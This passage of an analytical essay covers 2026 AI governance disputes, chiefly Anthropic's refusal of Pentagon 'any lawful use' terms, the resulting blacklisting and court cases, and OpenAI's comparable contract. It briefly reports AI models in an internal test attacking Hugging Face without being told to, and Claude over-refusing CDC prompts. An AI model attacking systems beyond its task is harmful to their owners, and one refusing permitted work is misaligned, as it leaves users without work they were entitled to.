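But keeping a model internal mainly protects against misuse by customers, which did not cause the incidents of 2026. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that they were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full hacking abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Research often requires a model without its usual restrictions, so a model can be more dangerous inside the company than it would be on sale.

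Staff using a model for ordinary work carries risks too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and then used the failures to design new tests. This was a competent response, but OpenAI discovered the problem through staff using the model.

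An internal-only policy could also increase the danger. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build a stronger one, and gains an advantage that competitors can't buy. The company would appear to be sacrificing a lot while speeding up the research that worries its own staff. In reply to Axios, Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

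Outsiders would also know less about a withheld model than about one on sale, because they couldn't test it. Legal requirements only partly make up for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with American and European rules, covers the company's released models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. In other cases, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose and on any evaluators it gives access.

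## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Two days earlier, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had warned that he would blacklist the company if it refused. The lawsuits that followed put private emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record, so outsiders know far more about this refusal than about Google's or Microsoft's.

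### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

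That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

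Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to him about the latest draft contract.

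The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | The judge suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | Washington | The appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | California | The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
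| 25 September | Washington | The appeals court upheld the second designation by 2–1 |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

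### What was the punishment for?

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply chain risk. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

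The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

If the Washington court is right, the government penalized Anthropic for the refusal itself. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Google, for example, told the government that it lacked the resources for the drone-swarm contest, and is not known to have been penalized.

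Michael's memo justifying the designation supports both readings. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its limits, then increased again when the company took the dispute to the press. Lin's strongest evidence is that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and never identified a supply chain risk. But the demand for "any lawful use" was new, so the Pentagon could have come to see the limits as unacceptable regardless of the publicity.

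### Autonomous weapons and the limits of the system

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is about what the technology can do, so it could be evidence of competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's position came from training and testing Claude, and in January he based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In his public refusal, he says that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable but the Pentagon did not accept. The offer makes the stated reason more believable, because a company that rejected these weapons on principle would be unlikely to offer to help develop them.

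A model can be a useful analyst and still be unfit to control a weapon. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 vehicles, 100 enemy and 9,900 civilian, and gets 99% of each kind right. It flags 99 enemy vehicles and 99 civilian ones as targets, so half of its targets are wrong. An officer who checks each one can catch many of those mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon would attack all 198.

Amodei's statement does not include an error rate, a test or a level of reliability at which Anthropic would agree, though his emails to the Pentagon may have contained more detail. His claim is about "frontier AI systems" in general, and someone who had seen a chatbot make mistakes could say the same without testing anything. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of competence than OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, for which OpenAI named specific faults that its tests had found.

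The claim seems to be true, or at least the Pentagon did little to refute it. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the leading models share this weakness, the other suppliers either hadn't looked for it, chose not to mention it, or were content to let the Pentagon judge.

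The government's lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model's over-refusal is poor evidence of how the company's executives would treat a military customer.

### Surveillance and the limits of the law

The ban on mass surveillance of Americans rests mainly on values. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now piece them together automatically. Amodei argues that this kind of mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully didn't satisfy him.

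In private, Anthropic also made a reliability argument, telling the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic's position is that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in either area.

Testers could check whether Claude collects too much data, but fixing that fault would not remove Anthropic's main objection. A model that collected exactly what its user wanted would be better at the surveillance that Amodei calls undemocratic. The surveillance refusal is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders value, but very little evidence of how well they understand their system.

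### What the refusal cost

The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had reported earlier that month. If the Pentagon was spending the $200 million evenly over two years, about $140 million was left when Anthropic refused.

The blacklisting threatened much more. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been 14% of its annual revenue at the February rate.

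Anthropic needed to show the court serious harm, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. It also had a reason to reassure its customers, and on 5 March Amodei (2026) told them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. The estimate and the reassurance are compatible, because the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, while the estimate assumed that Hegseth's wider ban would stand.

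The full ban lasted about four weeks before the California court suspended it. In that time more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and under the Washington ruling it can still keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors run. In April the Washington court had described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. That seems about right for the exclusion from Pentagon systems, but not for a ban on all business with military contractors.

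To judge Anthropic's motive, an outsider needs to know how much the company expected, on 26 February, to lose by refusing. It already knew about Hegseth's threat by then. Suppose it thought there was a one in four chance that the government would impose the full ban and win in court, and that this would cost $2 billion. The expected loss from the ban would be $500 million, more than three times what remained of the contract, so the risk of being blacklisted would make up most of what Anthropic expected to lose.

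Penalties like this one change which companies refuse. In the earlier invented example, a contract paid a lab 200, a failure on the job cost it 1,000, and declining earned it a reputation worth 100. A lab declined if it put the failure risk above 10%. If the customer adds a penalty of 300 for declining, the lab declines only when:

200 − 1,000 × risk < 100 − 300

Refusing now requires a risk above 40%, so the lab that tested its system and found a 15% failure risk accepts the contract. Fewer labs will refuse on reliability grounds if they expect this treatment, and those that still refuse probably have another reason too. Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives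 other technology suppliers a similar warning, though CCIA had filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Principle, staff or customers?

Anthropic's leaders may have refused on principle, but they could also have wanted to keep their employees or attract customers.

The best evidence that Anthropic acted on principle is how it behaved before the dispute became public. Both limits were already in its military terms, and Amodei defended them in private emails from December onwards. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to hold out in private for weeks.

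In his memo, Michael made the opposite accusation, that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its own "public relations". Amodei did publish a long essay in January calling for limits on both uses, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times two weeks before the refusal. Anthropic also gained from the attention, as Claude then became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and it told the California court that the businesses that contacted it expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Defying the government was therefore a strange way to try to win customers.

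Anthropic may have refused in order to keep its staff, which is a more serious alternative explanation. Google's Maven contract had led to resignations in 2018, and 38 people from major AI companies filed a brief criticising the government's actions in this dispute. Suppose 50 researchers would have left if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and replacing each would have cost $5 million. The total of $250 million is more than the whole contract was worth. Keeping staff could therefore explain why Anthropic turned down the money, but it explains less well why the company risked billions, unless it feared a much larger exodus.

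Principle and staff pressure are also hard to separate when the staff share the principle. In predicting Anthropic's next decision, it may make little difference whether Amodei keeps refusing because of his own beliefs or his researchers' beliefs, unless the researchers lose their influence, as Google's seem to have done between 2018 and 2026.

Some evidence could help distinguish these explanations. Internal messages from before 26 February might show whether executives were discussing resignations or sales. The draft contract that Michael thought was nearly agreed would show whether Anthropic was ready to soften its wording after the penalty. It would also help to know how Anthropic responds when a less famous customer asks for the same exceptions without press attention.

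Amodei says in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by barring Chinese-linked firms, but he doesn't name the firms, say what period the figure covers or explain how Anthropic calculated it. If the figure is right, Anthropic gave up more by barring those firms than the Pentagon contract could have paid.

The decision is evidence of a commitment to America's lead in AI, and it also kept Claude away from possible competitors. In the Pentagon dispute, it mainly counts against President Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left" company working against the military. Anthropic had wanted to supply the Pentagon and, by Amodei's account, was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks.

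### How much Anthropic still allowed

Anthropic refused very little of what the Pentagon wanted to do. By January 2026 its military terms permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Its surveillance ban covered only Americans. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude.

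According to Fox News, the Pentagon said it wanted neither of the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was mostly about who decides, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. The fight still suggests that the clause forbidding these uses had some force, since the Pentagon could have ignored an empty one.

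The case for the Pentagon's position is reasonable, but it supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, not telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception, and a commander can't plan an operation that depends on reaching a company by phone.

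Anthropic also had no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the limits, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and couldn't alter or switch off a model once it was installed. The Washington court replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". On that reasoning, if a company trained its limits into the model, they would be much harder for a customer to break, but the government would have an even stronger reason to exclude the company.

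The lack of access became a problem after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use of Claude. He could say that Anthropic's terms allowed that kind of operation, but he had to rely on the military and its contractors to learn what Claude had done in it.

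Claude remained in military use after the refusal, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to phase it out. Amodei promised to keep supplying the models "at nominal cost" in the meantime, because he didn't want troops to lose them during major combat operations. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos Preview.

### OpenAI's version of the same limits

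Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement barred mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, limits much like Anthropic's. OpenAI published part of the contract, then added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later after heavy criticism.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
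|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, consistent with applicable law |
| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, with models that run only in the cloud, OpenAI's own safety filters and security-cleared OpenAI staff |

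OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control. One of those rules is the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The current policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's clause therefore forbids little that "any lawful use" would allow.

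The two companies' surveillance limits are closer. OpenAI's amended clause covers data the government buys, which addresses the gap in the law that Amodei had described. Its use of "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental, but Anthropic's term "mass" is also open to interpretation.

OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits, since its filters and staff could detect a forbidden use that Anthropic would never have seen. Outsiders can't check how well this works. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but he was describing his main competitor, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

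It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits and punished Anthropic for its own. One possible reason is the wording, because OpenAI's weapons clause left the final decision with the government. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which is another possible reason. In either case, two companies can announce the same refusal and be bound by quite different contracts.

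### A second refusal, dropped the same day

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its well-known promise to stop training when safeguards were inadequate. Two days later, the company risked billions of dollars to keep two other refusals.

This is partly because Anthropic had no business in autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance to lose, whereas the pause pledge could have stopped work on its main product until the safeguards were ready. The use bans also achieve part of their purpose whatever other companies do, while Anthropic doubted that a pause would if it paused alone. Even if OpenAI helps with surveillance, Anthropic has kept its own model out of it.

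Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon would have led someone judging the company by it to trust its pause pledge too much, while the dropped pledge would probably have led them to expect Anthropic to give in to Hegseth.
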